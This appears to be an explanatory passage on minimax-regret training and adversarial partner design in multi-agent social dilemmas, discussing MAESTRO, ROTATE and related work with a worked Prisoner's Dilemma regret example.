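In a social dilemma, an agent's regret depends on its partners as well as the level. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) searches for difficult combinations of the two. In the paper's illustration, separately choosing the level and the opponent with the highest average regret gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, although another pair has 0.6. Regret estimates become inaccurate as opponents learn, so the method keeps frozen copies of past agents and a separate set of levels for each. Its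 guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games, so they don't apply to social dilemmas.

Designers would first have to decide whose reward counts. If only the agent's own reward counts, defecting always gives zero regret in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the method would train the agent to defect. If the players' total reward counts, cooperating always gives zero regret, even against a defector, so the method would produce an agent as exploitable as one with a prosocial reward.

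Repetition makes the choice of partners important. Imagine ten rounds of this game in which only the agent's own reward counts. One possible partner always cooperates. Another cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The agent can't tell them apart until it defects. If it cooperates until round $k$ and defects from then on, its regret is

$$2k-2 \ \text{ with the unconditional cooperator,} \qquad 20-2k \ \text{ with the unforgiving partner.}$$

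The larger of the two regrets is lowest, at 10 points, if the agent first defects in round 5 or 6. Minimax-regret training could therefore produce an agent that cooperates for half the game and then defects. If a constant defector replaced the unconditional cooperator, the agent would do well to cooperate in the first round and, if its partner did too, keep cooperating until the last round.

No policy has zero regret with both the unconditional cooperator and the unforgiving partner. Regret can be unavoidable in this way even when players share all rewards. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that must pick up different objects at the same moment. If one possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, any policy will sometimes fail with at least one of them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment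 Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that unavoidable regret can also stall training, because an adversary may keep choosing levels where the agent can't reduce its regret, even though the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposes a refined objective that lets learning continue.

An adversary that designs partners can also raise the agent's regret by producing saboteurs, which work well with their ideal partner but ruin the outcome in situations that arise only with the agent in training. The agent learns little about cooperation from them. ROTATE discourages this by training partners to remain competent from every situation they encounter in training. In Overcooked and a foraging game where teammates share all rewards, its agents did better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained by earlier methods.

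In a social dilemma, the same safeguard could remove useful partners. A player that stops cooperating after being exploited lowers the reward available from then on, much as a saboteur does. An unforgiving partner might fail ROTATE's standard, while a tit-for-tat player might pass because cooperation with it can resume. ROTATE also assumes that teammates respond only to the current state, so they could reciprocate only if the state included past moves.

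Regret also becomes harder to estimate, because the designer needs a good response to every partner. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) reports that agents trained to raise their worst-case reward did better on average than agents trained to lower their worst-case regret. It suggests this may be because the best responses used to calculate regret were too approximate.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward correctly expresses the intended goal even in rare situations. For a group of agents, designers would have to specify how to weigh total reward against equality, and whether an agent should keep helping a partner that exploits it. If they get this wrong, the adversary will find situations where the agent falls short of the specified goal, but it can't reveal that the goal itself is mistaken.
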